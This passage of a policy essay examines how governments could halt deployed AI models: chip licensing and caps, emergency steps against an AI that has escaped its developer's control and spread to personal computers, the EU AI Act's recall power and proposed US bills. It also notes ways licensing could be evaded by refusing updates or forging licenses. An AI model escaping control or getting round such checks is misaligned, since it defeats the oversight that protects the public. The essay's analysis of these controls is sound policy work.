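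Inference-only chips are meant to let people keep using existing models while training stops. If the danger came from a model already in use, more of these chips would mean more places to run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that some current inference-only chips could be adapted for training without much effort.

A ban on making new chips appeals to planners because it involves few parties. Advanced chips come from dozens of factories, which are expensive, fragile and hard to hide, so rival governments could check each other's compliance without inspecting any software. Barnett and colleagues think such a ban could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, but it would not affect existing chips or models already running.

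*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. A state could plausibly threaten a single training campus, but hardly a finished model running in dozens of cloud regions, some of them in allied countries.

### A license in every chip

Offline licensing is the most useful of these ideas for a deployed model. Each chip can perform a set number of operations, then stops or slows down severely until its owner gets a new signed license from a regulator or an international body. The license can arrive on a storage device, so the method also works on networks with no outside connection.

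Al Ramiah and colleagues want such licenses mainly to catch large training runs, but a chip that counts all its operations will count inference too. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent anyone from using 16,000 H100s, the number that serves the imaginary model Heron, for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. It can then allow each chip at most 10²⁵ ÷ 16,000, or about 6 × 10²⁰, operations. The chip would use these up in three and a half days at full speed, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or in about 18 days at a fifth of that speed.

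A regulator who refused to renew the chip licenses would therefore stop every copy of Heron within a few weeks, whoever was running it. Expiring licenses in a developer's own serving software can't do this, because a thief can use different software. Licensed chips would stop for a thief, for the host of an open-weight model and for a ministry with a sealed copy. But they would also stop for everyone else's models unless the regulator renewed the licenses of people doing other work, and it would need a way to identify them.

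The main weakness of offline licensing is getting it installed. A firmware update could add it to existing chips fairly quickly, but someone who expects to defy a halt can refuse the update, and a well-equipped group might remove it or forge a license. Tamper-resistant chips would be much safer but would take years to develop and spread. Armed forces would also object to licensing, for the same reasons they would object to a model that expires. Offline licensing could eventually limit how long a halt takes, but it is too slow and too far from universal use to rely on in an emergency.

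One design for a hardware cap limits training but not inference. Each chip attaches a receipt to its results that records how much computation went into them. The cap is based on these receipts, which inspectors can add up for a finished model, back to its random starting weights.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers limiting the computing hardware a person may own to 5,000 trillion operations a second, which allows five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. Five H100s have 400 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights need, while sixteen A100s of the larger type have 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough. The limit is meant to stop secret research, but it would allow one person to run a copy of the model and prevent another from doing so, depending on the age of their chips.

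### Emergencies

Barnett and colleagues add a separate list for emergencies such as an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Authorities would first have to find the machines it is running on, perhaps by tracing internet addresses. They could also slow its spread by fixing security flaws in advance, checking the identity of people who rent chips or open accounts, and asking the public not to cooperate with it.

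Switching off an AI system that is confined to data centers is technically fairly simple. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could stop one that has spread to large numbers of personal computers. The last resorts they list for further study are cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing cyber weapons. Any of these could kill people who depend on hospitals and water pumps, so a government would need to be very sure that the AI would do more harm. Barnett and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would limit the damage without stopping the AI.

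Some of the preparation is administrative and requires no new hardware. Governments could start recording where AI chips go, inspect large data centers and agree on whom to call at each one. This work gets harder the longer they wait, because the number of chips and owners keeps growing.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission gained this power in August 2026. Article 93 uses the word "requests" for these demands, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a demand, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead.

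The provider is usually the developer, so for Claude the order would go to Anthropic. Article 93 doesn't apply to Amazon or Google merely because they run copies of the model, so Anthropic would have to get them to act. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, meaning products built on a model. They can also issue orders to distributors and business users, and require a recall within at most 15 working days.

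The order applies to the EU market, wherever the servers are. It would cover a server in Virginia that answers a request from Paris through a global endpoint, but might not cover one in Frankfurt that answers only Americans. Operators would probably comply by refusing European customers, and could keep every copy running for the rest of the world. That would protect Europeans from a model that gives them bad advice, but would do little about one that helps a criminal outside Europe attack a European power grid.

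The Commission could order Moonshot to recall Kimi K3 from Europe, but because the model's weights are open, Moonshot couldn't stop a German company's private copy. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the French armed forces' models.

### American bills in December 2026

The United States has no law written for halting deployed models, which is why the Commerce Department used export controls in June. Members of Congress have since proposed several. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Three months earlier, a draft under negotiation in the Senate would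 have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. Its sponsors had announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so the government could order a halt before it had the evaluators meant to tell it when a halt is necessary.

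Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing.

A fourth bill, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, deals with shutdown more directly. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Requiring a kill switch would put developers with military customers in a difficult position, since Anthropic defended itself against the Pentagon by saying it didn't have one.

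| Law or bill | Status | Who receives the order | Are hosts bound? | Copies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The provider, usually the developer | Not directly | Only if they serve the EU |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably the developer | Unclear | Probably, if an American company runs them |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The developer that needs a license | Unclear | Same as above |
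| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Probably the developer | Unclear | Same as above |
| Lieu's bill | Bill | The AI company | Unclear | Same as above |

The entries for the American bills are inferences from public descriptions, which focus on the companies that develop models. The power to order a host directly matters more when the host doesn't cooperate. In June an order to the developer alone was enough because Amazon cooperated. If OpenAI received an order and Microsoft thought its license entitled it to keep serving the model, the government would need to issue a second order to Microsoft, under a law that allowed it.

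American law could reach many of the copies running abroad through the companies that run them, such as Amazon in Frankfurt. It couldn't stop Singapore from using a sealed copy of Gemini, or a Chinese host from serving an American open-weight model. A bill that named operators as well as developers would close most of the legal gap inside the United States, but it wouldn't cover these two cases.

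### What should count as an emergency

Legislators also have to decide how severe a risk must be before the government can act. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

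If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, Fable 5 was far below that threshold. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule under which the government could not have withdrawn its product. The rule still has merit, because it gives a court something definite to check. Its weakness is the word "imminent", since a model that gradually makes attacks easier for thousands of criminals could do far more than $1 billion of damage without any single attack being imminent.

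The draft also gives independent evaluators up to 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, far longer than the June withdrawal took.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues more broadly that proposals from Congress and California in November assume someone will recognize an imminent catastrophe, without settling what evidence would be enough or whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. The second problem is easier to fix. When Anthropic next retires a model, it could ask Amazon and Google to stop their copies on the same afternoon and have an outside inspector check the result. Customers would lose access to the old model a few months early, but everyone involved would learn how long a shutdown takes.

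### The case for acting before deployment

Most of these plans concentrate on training because prevention involves fewer parties. A developer can stop a dangerous model on its own before release, but afterwards several cloud companies may have to act, or hundreds of unlisted hosts if the weights are public. Barnett and colleagues argue that controlling dangerous AI after deployment "will require much more invasive measures, and may not be possible at all". Governments therefore have a reason to inspect a few large companies now if they want to avoid searching private servers later.

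The argument is strongest for open-weight models and for the most dangerous abilities, where an incomplete halt may be useless. The advantage is smaller for a closed model with a moderate flaw, such as Fable 5.

Some dangers appear only in use, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives as a reason to prepare corrections for models after release. If tests catch nine dangerous models out of ten, the tenth is still released, and only halting its running copies can deal with it. Better testing therefore reduces how often deployed models need to be halted but doesn't remove the need to prepare for it.

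Stopping research also has drawbacks, which depend on how much is stopped. Pausing a single training run does little to the developer beyond delaying it, but a worldwide cap on computing does much more harm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that caps may slow the discovery of better methods, which would delay useful discoveries along with harmful ones. Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt would delay some benefits, but argue that many advantages of narrower AI would remain available. Even so, some patients might wait longer for treatments that a more general system could have found.

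Emergency powers can be abused at either stage. The Commerce Department issued its June order without review by other agencies, and a government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or to help a rival. A body that issued licenses for every AI chip would have even more power, since it could shut down a country's hospitals and banks by declining to renew the licenses.

Acting before release makes some abuse of government power harder to notice. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers, reporters and members of Congress demanded an explanation, but a model that officials quietly refuse to license has no customers to complain. Written reasons, quick court review and orders that expire unless renewed would help limit abuse both before and after release. In a real emergency, court review needs to come after the halt, because a developer that can keep serving the model during the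 case has an incentive to prolong it.
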